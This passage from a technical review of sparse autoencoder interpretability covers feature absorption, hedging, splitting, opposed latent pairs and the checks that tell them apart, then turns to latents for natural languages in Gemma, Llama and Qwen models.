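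The evidence is mixed on whether larger dictionaries have more absorption. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption worsened between 4,000 and 65,000 latents for nearly every SAE design. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tested SAEs with 512 to 131,000 latents and measured how well the best single latent detected a parent feature, such as words that begin with "a". Detection got worse at first as the SAEs grew, then improved at the largest sizes, where more parents and children had latents at the same time. The largest SAE contained 114,762 pairs of latents that fired like parent and child. The two studies used different measures and ranges of sizes, so their results need not conflict, but one cannot assume that a larger dictionary always has more absorption.

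### When the parent latent still fires weakly

Absorption is often incomplete. In the toy model, a single direction for "parent plus child" works perfectly only if the two strengths keep a fixed ratio. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent's latent sometimes fired weakly to correct the difference:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
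|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

A child latent whose decoder direction has length one, and which fires at 1.27 and supplies 1.00 of the child's direction, also supplies √(1.27² − 1.00²) = 0.78 of the parent's. The parent's latent supplies the remainder, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the parent's strength is 0.75, the child latent already supplies all of it, so the parent's latent does not fire.

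The original absorption rate would exclude the second and third rows because the main latent is active in both. The SAEBench score for the second row is 0.78/(0.78 + 0.22) = 0.78.

Partial absorption also makes the lift depend on the firing threshold. In this table, the latents co-fire in the second and third rows at a threshold of zero but never at 0.5, although the parent's latent still fires normally when the child is absent. A lift that starts well above 1 and falls sharply as the threshold rises therefore suggests partial absorption. One can check this by comparing the parent's latent's average strength on tokens where the child's latent fires with its average strength on other tokens.

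Absorption can also occur when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another version of the toy model, 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 when the child was present and 1.00 when the child was absent. The child's decoder direction had absorbed only part of the parent's.

### Checking a suspicious pair

Five checks, roughly in order of cost, help to distinguish absorption from exclusion between siblings:

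| Check | Parent and absorbed child | Exclusive siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Does one label entail the other? | Yes | No |
| Does the specific latent's decoder contain the general direction? | Yes | Only directions that the siblings share |
| Does a probe find the general property while its latent is silent? | Yes | No |
| Does ablation show that the specific latent supplies the general property? | Yes | No |
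| What is the lift in a dictionary that resists absorption? | Well above 1 | Near 0 |

One test for absorption is whether one latent's label at least roughly entails the other's. The labels must not come from the latents' own firing, because a latent that skips "short" could then get the label "words beginning with S, except short", which hides the entailment. With independent labels, one can calculate how often the general label holds when the specific one does. A share near 100% suggests absorption may be present, and the toy model with exceptions shows that 95% is enough for partial absorption. A latent for a script and one for a language written in it could be parent and child in this sense. If neither label even roughly entails the other, as with "French" and "Japanese", absorption of one by the other is an unlikely explanation.

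The cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and the probe can be small even when absorption is strong, as with latent 1085, so one should multiply it by the latent's activation and compare the result with the total projection onto the probe. Small similarities can also arise by chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, the cosine similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.021. About one random direction in nine would therefore pass a threshold of 0.025, but a similarity of 0.12 is nearly six standard deviations from zero.

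A positive cosine similarity between two latents' decoder directions does not show which kind of pair they are. Two siblings that have both absorbed their parent have directions p + c₁ and p + c₂. If p, c₁ and c₂ are perpendicular and equally long, the siblings have a similarity of 0.5, and the parent and a fully absorbed child have a similarity of 0.71. Telling the pairs apart therefore requires a separate estimate of the parent's direction, usually from a probe. If there are no labels to train a probe, the siblings' average decoder direction may help. *HiPACE* (2026) used the family average in place of the parent and found that, in the middle layers of a Pythia model, decoder directions showed a parent–child signal that firing statistics had missed.

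Absorption also makes the parent latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. The encoder direction contains a negative component of the child's direction, which switches the parent off when the child is present, but the decoder direction has no such component. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) treats this asymmetry as characteristic of absorption. It can have other causes, so it is evidence of absorption but not proof.

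A probe can test whether the general property is present in the model's activations when its latent does not fire. The probe should learn the property from tokens on which the specific latent does not fire, because otherwise it might learn "short" as a special case. If it then detects that "short" starts with S when the S latent does not fire, the activations contain the general property. French and Japanese are separate categories, so a probe for French should give a negative result on tokens where only the Japanese latent fires. A latent's failure to fire is weak evidence of absorption on its own, because latents miss cases for many reasons, and Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with a low L0 tend to have first-letter latents with low recall. Absorption also requires another latent to supply the missing direction.

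A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so ablation is needed to test whether the model uses it. If a specific latent has absorbed a general property, ablating that latent should weaken the model's performance on a task that needs the property. But ablating a latent for "short" could also affect the model in ways unrelated to the word starting with S. Removing the general direction from the latent before ablating it controls for this, and performance should then no longer drop. If the model has already moved the information to another token, ablation may have no effect even when absorption has occurred.

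Measuring lift again in a dictionary that avoids absorption can help tell absorption from a real category. When a child feature always comes with its parent, their true lift is one divided by the parent's firing rate, which is 4 in the first toy model. The measured lift between parent and child should rise towards this value in the new dictionary, while the lift between exclusive siblings should stay near zero. The comparison is valid only if both dictionaries have latents for the same features.

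### Dictionaries built to resist absorption

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-tested option. Their early latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so an early latent for female words still has to fire on "Lily" even when a later latent is specific to that name. Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared it with the BatchTopK SAE described above. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and the average number of latents needed to represent each first letter fell from three to one. In the children's-stories model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a general latent for female names without gaps, as well as latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

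The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations than BatchTopK (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Using ten nested levels instead of five reduced absorption slightly further but made the latents harder to interpret and the reconstructions less useful to the model. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and that it worsened only slightly as the dictionary grew. However, the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs across the benchmark was clearest at L0 values of 40 to 200, and the results for the smaller model Pythia-160M showed substantially different patterns.

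Nested training also introduces a different error, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* shows that when a dictionary is too narrow to represent all the features, its latents mix in parts of correlated features. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE act as narrow dictionaries, so they have this problem. Changing the weight of each level's loss can improve the balance between hedging and absorption, but it eliminates neither. Since hedging also affects anti-correlated features, exclusion that persists in a Matryoshka SAE is not proof of a real category.

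Nesting in a Matryoshka SAE protects a parent latent from absorption by a child only if the parent belongs to an earlier level. If both first appear in the same level, every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other, and the incentive for absorption remains. In the SAE trained by Bussmann and colleagues, the levels end at latents 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, so a latent's index gives its level. If exclusion disappears in a Matryoshka SAE, that is good evidence of absorption, but if it persists between two latents in the same level, that is little evidence either way.

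Several newer methods try to improve on this:

- **Distilled Matryoshka SAEs.** Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, repeatedly trained an SAE and kept the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds they had 197 latents, whose encoder directions they fixed in new SAEs. These had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but finding the 197 latents required much more computation, and automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. The main version exempts these latents from the L0 limit, which may itself reduce absorption because they save nothing by staying silent. A version without the exemption showed similar trends.
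- **Penalties on overlap and inconsistency.** *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty on activations to reduce splitting and absorption. It contrasts this with OrtSAE, which pushes decoder directions apart and applies the same penalty to all latents, including rare ones. Combining the two brought further improvements. Removing either component of C²R's own method badly damaged reconstruction or made latents combine more concepts.
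- **Explicit hierarchies.** *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) separates top-level from low-level latents and also penalises the reconstruction error of the top level alone. The top-level latents partly serve to route activations to the low-level ones. To the extent that the architecture forces a parent and child to fire together, their co-firing is weak evidence about the model.
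- **Matching pursuit.** *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests matching pursuit SAEs on the artificial hierarchy from the Matryoshka work, but their poor recovery of features on SynthSAEBench makes them a doubtful choice for this check.

The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can also show how well a dictionary passes the fifth check. Its trees contain 10,752 parent–child pairs, and because no parent fires on more than about 40% of samples, each pair has a true lift of at least about 2.5. If both features in a pair have latents that are accurate except for the parent's gaps, a lift near zero between those latents points to absorption. With sibling exclusivity switched on, the lift between sibling latents in the same SAE should be near zero. A dictionary whose latents have the right lift for both kinds of pair on artificial data is a better choice for checking a real pair than one with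 only a low first-letter absorption score.

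## Ruling out other effects of training that keep latents apart

Besides absorption, several effects of training can reduce how often two latents fire together, even when neither feature implies the other, as with French and Japanese. Some act every time the autoencoder encodes a token, and others act only through the learned weights, so the two kinds need different checks.

### A fixed number of active latents

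Under TopK, almost every token has exactly k active latents, so each latent that fires takes a place from another. Let bᵢ be 1 on tokens where latent i fires and 0 elsewhere, and let pᵢ be its firing rate. The bᵢ add up to k on every token, so their sum has zero variance. That variance is also the sum of the separate variances, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. Therefore

Σ Cov(bᵢ, bⱼ) over all i ≠ j = −Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

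The average covariance is negative whatever the text contains. If all m latents fire equally often, the average correlation is −1/(m − 1), or about −0.00006 for 16,384 latents.

The budget's effect on lift depends mostly on k. When latent i fires, k − 1 others fire with it, while the average over all tokens is k − pᵢ others. Its average lift with the other latents, weighted by their firing rates, is therefore (k − 1)/(k − pᵢ), or roughly 1 − 1/k. This is 0.98 at k = 64 and 0.95 at k = 20, so at ordinary settings the budget leaves the average pair close to independent. At k = 2 the average lift is about 0.5, and at k = 1 every pair is mutually exclusive.

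The average does not determine the effect on a particular pair. With k = 64 and 16,384 equally common latents, the identity would also hold if each latent never fired with 255 others and was independent of the rest. The budget is most likely to stop two latents from firing together when they respond to the same tokens with similar scores, close to the cut-off.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term rank interference for cases where higher-ranked latents keep a latent with a positive score from firing. In its example, the input is a single number x, k is 2, and three latents have scores of 1, x + 2 and 2 − x. The first latent fires at x = −2 and x = 2 but not at x = 0, where the other two both score 2.

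Rank interference shows up in the silent latent's score before the cut-off is applied, on tokens where the other latent fires. A positive score just below the cut-off suggests that the limit of k active latents is keeping the pair apart. Encoding the same tokens with a larger k tests this directly, because the pair should then start to fire together.

A positive score alone is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues examined first-letter latents in TopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, on tokens where a narrower latent fired and the letter's main latent did not. At k = 20, the main latent had a positive score on 85 to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12% for a random latent. But for k of 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger k would not have made it fire on most of those tokens.

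BatchTopK fixes only the total number of active latents in a batch, so the number n active on each token can vary. The covariances add up to Var(n) − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero if the latents are independent and positive if n varies more than it would under independence. In the BatchTopK autoencoder where some tokens activated one latent and others more than 80, the average covariance could well be positive.

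In a JumpReLU autoencoder, or a BatchTopK one after training, whether a latent fires depends only on its own score, so no limit on the number of active latents keeps them apart during encoding. But training the autoencoder to use few latents still shaped its weights, and re-encoding with a higher limit cannot undo that.

### Competition between similar directions

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the common SAE encoders from sparse coding, which finds a short list of activations for each token by repeated correction. If decoder directions have length one and each correction is a full step, the value of latent i before thresholding is

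dᵢ · (x − b) − Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)zⱼ over all j ≠ i

The first term measures how well the latent's direction matches the activation. The second subtracts the part of that match that other active latents already explain. Latents with similar directions therefore inhibit each other. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the activation, after subtracting the bias, is exactly the first direction. The second latent starts with a match of 0.8, but this falls to 0 once the first latent fires with strength 1.

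An ordinary SAE encoder corresponds to only the first correction. All activations are zero at the start, so there is nothing to subtract, and both latents in the example would fire unless the second had a threshold above 0.8. Training can still produce inhibition in the encoder by giving the second latent a negative weight on whatever distinguishes the first latent's tokens. Matching pursuit SAEs perform the subtraction directly.

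The typical sign of such an effect is a lift near zero between latents whose decoder directions have a high positive cosine similarity. One can take the tokens where only the first latent fires, subtract its contribution from the activation, and measure what remains along the second latent's direction. If almost nothing remains, the second latent didn't fire because there was nothing left for it to reconstruct. If as much remains as on tokens where the second latent fires, the model represented something that the autoencoder left out, and the exclusion is an encoder error.

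A small remainder does not rule out a real category. Sibling latents often share their parent's direction, so true alternatives can also have similar decoders, and each can leave little for the others to reconstruct.

### Splitting and very wide dictionaries

Feature splitting can also produce latents that never co-fire. In Dorrell's example, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

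Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, describe an idealised case in which a broad latent splits into narrow ones. Each narrow latent fires on a separate share of the broad latent's tokens, with the same activation and decoder direction as the broad latent. The narrow latents therefore never co-fire, even though their decoder similarity is 1. Any division of the tokens would give the same reconstruction, so the exclusion need not correspond to any distinction in the model.

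A real encoder can divide tokens only where their activations differ, so a split usually follows some property of the input. For example, the latents for lowercase and uppercase "L" divide tokens by letter case. Real fragments also overlap. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the tokens on which the letter's latent fired in an autoencoder with about 4,000 latents. They counted a latent in an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents as a fragment if at least half of the tokens it fired on were in that set. At an L0 of 40, the median letter had 579 fragments, which covered 75% of the original tokens, with 1.9 fragments firing on each covered token.

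The check for splitting is to look for a latent in a smaller dictionary that fires wherever any member of the group fires. Matching latents one at a time can miss the connection. In the idealised split, the similarity between the activations of the broad latent and those of one piece is the square root of that piece's share of the broad latent's average squared activation, so each of ten equal pieces has a similarity of only 0.32 with the broad latent.

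Suvorikova and colleagues compare whole dictionaries with optimal transport, which distributes the energy of one dictionary's latents over the other's at the lowest total transport cost. In the idealised case, each piece of a split latent receives exactly its share of the energy, but in a full dictionary the shares are less exact because the same energy has to be divided among all the latents. If a candidate group receives nearly all of one broad latent's energy, its members probably came from splitting that latent. They could still be values of a real variable, so one also has to check whether other dictionaries divide the tokens in the same places.

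Dorrell shows that if an L1 autoencoder's dictionary is wide enough, the best solution splits latents until at most one activates on each token. The French question from the opening example has activation (3, 1). A French latent and a question latent reconstruct it with an L1 penalty of 3 + 1 = 4. A single latent pointing at (3, 1) reduces the penalty to √10, or about 3.16. Using a single latent in this way lowers the penalty on any token where two latents with different directions would fire. Every pair of latents in the best solution is therefore mutually exclusive, even latents for compatible properties such as being French and being a question.

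In this limit, tokens that lie on the same ray from the bias can share a latent, and tokens within a distance λ of the bias need none. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four latents fired, one for each arm.

Exclusion should become more common as dictionaries grow. In the limit, where only one latent fires on each token, every pair would be exclusive, so exclusion would not be evidence about the model. Autoencoders in use are far from this limit, since tens of latents usually fire on each token, but it is still worth measuring a pair's lift in dictionaries of several widths at the same L0. If a French latent and a question latent co-fire freely in a small dictionary and stop doing so in a large one, the extra width is the likely cause. Latents for the values of a real one-of-K variable should already exclude each other in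 the smallest dictionary that has an accurate latent for each value.

### Opposed pairs and signed axes

Most SAEs allow only non-negative activations, so they need two latents, with directions d and −d, to represent a quantity that can lie on either side of a midpoint, such as sentiment. Training discourages the two from firing together. If they fired with strengths 5 and 2, strengths of 3 and 0 would give the same reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty. Such a pair has a lift near zero even though the model may represent a single continuous quantity rather than separate categories.

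Dorrell solved the one-dimensional case for the L1 design. When λ is small, one latent is enough if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of tokens. Otherwise the best solution uses two latents with opposite directions and puts the bias at the median, so neither latent fires on more than half of tokens. Adding more latents doesn't help, even if some tokens form a distant cluster. In a simulation with ten latents, only two became active.

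Opposed pairs are common among the latents that fire most often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* compared each latent with every other latent, multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Each latent's score was its highest product. Two exactly opposite latents score 1, because both similarities are −1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, and for GPT-2 and Gemma models.

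The researchers also tested whether dense latents come from the language model or from training the autoencoder. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents than the original autoencoder. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents had no such effect. The dense directions therefore come from the model, but the experiment does not show whether the model uses the two ends of each direction as alternatives.

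Some of these latents track a token's position in a sentence, paragraph or context, which varies by degree. One opposed pair followed how uncertain the model was about the next token. Others had no fixed meaning. For example, the two latents of a pair at layer 12 seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another.

Steering the model along several such pairs moved its output towards whatever the chosen latent had tracked in the same text. A language model judging the output found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from that text to compare against, and 53 to 80% when given examples from other texts. The two latents in such a pair are never active together, but one cannot name two values that they represent across texts.

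Autoencoders with signed activations can represent both sides with one latent. Zhu and colleagues' autoencoder keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, and one of its latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Dorrell notes that the dense opposed pairs disappear under this kind of activation function. Retraining with signed latents can therefore help identify the cause of a split. If a single latent replaces the pair, non-negativity probably caused the split.

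However, a signed latent does not have to correspond to a single meaningful axis. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose latents are inactive in a middle range and can fire positively or negatively outside it. They sampled 150 latents that used both signs, from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, and showed two language-model judges unlabeled text from each side. Of the 135 latents on which the judges agreed, only 2 had sides that were coherent opposites.

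The judges found the two sides of a signed latent unrelated in 64% of cases, compared with 65% for randomly paired latents and 63% for nearly opposite pairs in an ordinary non-negative design. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, and they could at least partly interpret both sides for only 36% of the signed latents. The audit is good evidence that opposite directions in these autoencoders seldom correspond to opposite concepts that people can name. It is weaker evidence about the pairs in Gemma because it did not examine dense latents separately.

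Geometry helps to explain why the two sides of a latent can be unrelated. Wieciech and colleagues show that if two equally common, mutually exclusive features have directions with a cosine similarity c of zero or less, representing both with the best single direction loses a share (1 + c)/2 of their energy. The loss is zero for exact opposites and one half for perpendicular features. An autoencoder with too few latents may combine two features in one latent despite some loss, and the features only have to be mutually exclusive for this to work.

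The opposite directions may also come from the model itself. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to store anti-correlated features in opposite directions when features have to share dimensions. If two features never occur together, they can share a line without interfering, because a non-negative readout for one stays at zero when the other is present. An autoencoder that learns an opposed pair from such a network has correctly found two features. The network can't represent both at full strength on the same token because they would cancel, but it may have learned this arrangement only because the two rarely occurred together in its training data.

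Wieciech and colleagues tested their design on artificial data of this kind. A single signed latent could represent a whole pair when only one pair was active at a time, but when two or more were active, fewer than 5% of pairs had a single latent that followed both members correctly. Tokens in a language model normally have many active features, so a signed autoencoder's failure to merge an opposed pair is weak evidence that the model has two separate features.

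A decoder cosine near −1 suggests that the autoencoder has split one signed quantity between two latents, but it also fits two opposed features. Plotting the activations of many tokens along the shared direction can help distinguish these cases. A single smooth hump with the bias near its middle suggests a continuous quantity. Separate clusters on either side, perhaps with a third for tokens that have neither feature, look more like categories.

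### Too few latents or too low an L0

Hedging, which mixes correlated features when a dictionary is too narrow, can also keep latents apart. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two features with perpendicular directions. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs. The second was present on 10% of inputs with the first and 20% of inputs without it, giving the pair a lift of 0.57. The latent learned the first feature plus a negative component of the second, in both its encoder and decoder.

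A calculation shows why this reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose the latent fires with strength 1 exactly when the first feature is present. On the other inputs, the second feature has an average strength of 0.2, so the bias should contain 0.2 of its direction. When the latent fires, the second feature's average strength is 0.1, so the latent's decoder should subtract 0.1 of that direction. A stronger L1 penalty did not remove the negative component, because the penalty does not make the latent fire more often. An autoencoder with two latents learned both features correctly.

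The negative component in the encoder lowers the latent's score whenever the second feature is present. A component of 0.1 would only reduce a score from 1 to 0.9, which is rarely enough to switch a latent off. But a latent in a language model can have negative components of many features, and its score may already be close to the threshold. Hedging can therefore turn mild anti-correlation in the text into something closer to exclusion. In the toy model, this required some correlation between the two features, because the latent had no component of the second feature when they were independent.

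Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language-model autoencoders by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continuing training, and calculating how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions and trained an unextended copy on the same tokens for comparison. On Gemma-2-2b, hedging was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but still present at 65,536. The same procedure can test whether hedging helps keep a pair of latents from firing together. It does if the new latents remove a negative component from one of the pair and the two then co-fire more often.

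A dictionary of the right width has a similar problem if its L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. The first was negatively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then initialized a second autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four features picked up negative components of the first feature but no components of one another.

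With 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that the correct dictionary is not a local optimum when L0 is too low, so better optimisation would not help. Low error at low L0 is therefore not evidence that latents are clean.

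Too high an L0 also mixed features, but many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, while every latent was affected at an L0 of 5. The errors from a low L0 were hard to reverse. An autoencoder whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong latents, but one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking L0 with the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Mixing makes latents less perpendicular, and in the toy model this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2b, the L0 chosen this way matched the L0 at which small groups of latents best detected known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0, which matters for anyone looking for exclusive latents in a public dictionary.

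A slightly negative decoder cosine and a low lift are reasons to suspect mixing in an individual pair, but they are not conclusive. Latents for the different values of a variable that always has a value can also have decoder directions that point away from each other. A better check is to measure the pair again at higher L0. If mixing was responsible, the cosine should move towards zero and the lift towards 1, whereas the lift should stay low if the features really exclude each other.

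The range of L0 values should not be too wide. In TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a letter's main latent fired on tokens where a narrower latent for that letter also fired. The rate was 41% at an L0 of 40, 91% at 160 and 99% at 640. At 640, however, the main latent also fired on at least half the words of about nine different letters. Co-firing at such a high L0 is poor evidence against exclusion, because the latents no longer track the same features.

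Hedging is worst in narrow dictionaries and splitting is worst in wide ones, so it helps to measure a pair's lift over a grid of widths and L0 values. If the lift stays near zero wherever both latents track their features accurately, these training effects are much less likely to explain it.

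## Applying the tests to latents for natural languages

Latents for natural languages are the strongest candidates for the values of a one-of-K variable. Reliable language labels exist outside the model, and absorption is unlikely because text being in one language does not imply that it is in another.

### Finding language latents

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched every layer of Google's Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used a parallel corpus, which has the same sentences in each language, so differences between languages should not come from the topic. The ten languages were Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. With 100 sentences in each, they calculated a latent's mean activation μ over all the tokens of a language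 and compared it with the other nine:

ν for language L = μ for L − (average of μ over the other nine languages)

They then ranked the latents by ν for each language. For most languages the top latent scored far above the rest, and for some the second-ranked latent also scored high. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, latent 13788 is strongly active on Chinese and almost inactive on the other languages.

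Averaging over the other nine languages can hide a high mean activation on one of them. For example, a latent with a mean activation of 40 on French, 30 on Spanish and 0 on the rest would score 40 − 30/9 = 36.7 for French and 30 − 40/9 = 25.6 for Spanish, so it could rank near the top for both.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used firing rates instead of strengths. Their method, SAE-LAPE, takes the share p_k of tokens in language k on which a latent fires, rescales these shares to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

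q_k = p_k / (p₁ + p₂ + … )

entropy = −Σ q_k ln q_k

With 15 languages, the entropy runs from 0 for a latent that fires in only one language to ln 15 = 2.71 for one that fires equally often in all of them. Two rules decide which latents count as language-specific:

- In at least one language, the latent fires on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text samples.
- No other language has a firing rate of half the highest rate or more.

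In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about 2.1 million latents passed, mostly in the middle and late layers. These SAEs encode the output of each layer's feed-forward block, whereas Deng and colleagues used the full activation vector that passes between layers. Counts for nine of the languages show a surprising pattern:

| Language | Latents | Share of the SAE's training documents |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 37 | Not a main language |
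| Japanese | 33 | Not a main language |
| Russian | 26 | Not a main language |
| Chinese | 24 | Not a main language |
| Korean | 22 | Not a main language |
| Italian | 18 | 4% |
| German | 13 | 8% |
| French | 11 | 7% |
| Spanish | 5 | 7% |

The languages with the most training text have the fewest latents. Feature splitting could explain this. If a dictionary has many narrow latents for Spanish, few of them will fire in 98% of Spanish samples, and the first rule excludes the rest. The counts therefore do not measure how well an SAE represents a language.

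The second rule is loose enough that a latent that fires on 40% of French tokens and 19% of Spanish tokens counts as French. One English latent in layer 15 has an entropy of 1.90, the same as if it fired equally often in about 6.7 languages (e^1.90).

Some of the selected latents also respond to a topic. Korean latent 125019, in layer 10, has an entropy of only 0.155, but GPT-4.1's description of it centres on King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. The four text samples on which it fires most strongly are in Korean, Vietnamese, German and English, so raising the firing threshold would make it look less specific to Korean.

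In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) repeated SAE-LAPE on text transliterated into the Latin alphabet and got almost entirely different latents for the same language. "Hindi" may therefore be the wrong name for a latent that responds to Hindi in its usual script. *LangFIR* (2026) looks for language latents using monolingual data, so the search does not require parallel text.

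### Identifying languages by counting latents

Andrylie and colleagues also used their latents to identify the language of a text. They counted how often each language's latents fired, over all tokens and layers, and chose the language with the highest count. On WiLI-2018, a standard test set, this was slightly less accurate than the widely used classifier fastText when the latents came from Llama 3.2 1B. The results for Gemma 2 were further behind, but almost entirely because of English:

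| Classifier | Accuracy | English texts identified | Average for the other 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B latents | 92.4% | 9.8% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B latents | 91.7% | 0% | 98.2% |
| fastText | 98.3% | 100% | 98.1% |

The precision and recall for each language imply that the 9B classifier labelled at least 85% of the English texts as Turkish. English had the fewest latents of any language in both Gemma models, so a few stray firings of Turkish latents could outnumber the English ones. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that the bias is worse in Gemma because its JumpReLU SAEs do not limit the number of active latents per token.

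Identifying a text's language accurately is not evidence that the latents for different languages are mutually exclusive. If French latents fire 300 times in a French text and Spanish latents fire 120 times, the classifier still labels the text correctly, even if every Spanish firing is on a token where a French latent also fires.

### Why parallel text cannot settle exclusivity

In a parallel corpus, each sentence is in one language by design. Suppose each of the ten languages has 100 sentences of 40 tokens, and a French and a Japanese latent each fire on 30% of the tokens in their own language and nowhere else. Each latent fires on 1,200 of the 40,000 tokens, so we would expect 36 co-firings by chance. There are none, so the upper bound on the lift is 0.08.

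Counting sentences instead of tokens doesn't help. Each latent fires in 100 of the 1,000 sentences, so two latents that fired independently would share about ten sentences, and sharing none is still significant. But the result only confirms that the latents track the labels and that no sentence has two labels.

Parallel text can still provide evidence against exclusion. If latents for two languages often fire on the same tokens of a monolingual text, at least one of them is not specific to its language. But parallel text cannot show what happens when a token could belong to either language. Testing that requires mixed text.

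### A French noun after a Spanish sentence

Deng and colleagues created such text by having GPT-4o write sentences that end in a noun, then replacing the noun with its equivalent in other languages. An English sentence about a museum visit, for example, could end in "gallery" or in the Spanish "galería". There were five sentences for each language of the opening text, or prefix. They measured the mean activation of language latents on the final noun, first on its own and then after the prefix. With a Spanish prefix, the results for Gemma 2 2B were:

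| Noun | Spanish latent | Latent for the noun's own language |
|---|---|---|
| French | Rises from a low level | Falls |
| Korean | Rises from a low level, but less than for French | Falls, but less than for French |

The Spanish latent was less active on the foreign nouns than on Spanish nouns after the same prefix. Both the rises and the falls were larger in deeper layers. Deng and colleagues report the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and for prefixes in other languages, including Japanese and Thai.

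These latents clearly depend on context as well as on the word itself. Their opposite movements would also fit Spanish and French being competing values of one variable. But the French latent could fall without any competition from Spanish. If it tracks how much of the recent text is French, any long non-French prefix would lower it. One could check this by replacing the Spanish prefix with numbers or code of the same length. A similar fall in the French latent would point to the smaller share of French text as the cause, while a much larger fall after Spanish would suggest competition.

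Deng and colleagues suggest that the difference between French and Korean may be due to the similarity of Spanish and French. The writing system could also matter, because a Korean noun is immediately identifiable from its script, while identifying a French noun in the Latin alphabet depends more on context.

Intermediate average activations cannot establish graded membership, in which a French noun in a Spanish sentence counts as partly French and partly Spanish. If the Spanish latent has a mean activation of 8 over five nouns, it could be at 8 on all five, or at 20 on two and 0 on three. The first pattern would be graded, while in the second each noun would count as either Spanish or not. Telling these apart requires both latents' activations on each noun.

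*Qwen-Scope* (2026), the report on a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, has a similar result for text that a model writes itself. Models sometimes unexpectedly switch into Chinese mid-response. In all five models tested, the average score of a Chinese latent, before the SAE zeroes low scores, rose gradually over the tokens leading up to the switch and peaked at the switch. This suggests that the model's tendency towards Chinese varies by degree. However, the average would also rise gradually if the score jumped suddenly in every response, but at different distances from the switch.

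Andrylie and colleagues describe a misclassified natural sentence in which latents for two languages fire. The sentence is in German and gives the name of the Russian chess player Olga Girja in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A Russian latent in layer 6 fires on the Cyrillic, and another in layer 10 fires on both versions of the name. German latents also fire, but the Russian ones fire more consistently in the deeper layers, and the classifier labeled the sentence Russian. German and Russian latents are therefore not mutually exclusive within a sentence. They may still be exclusive on each token, since the Russian latents fire mainly on the name.

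### Latents shared by related languages

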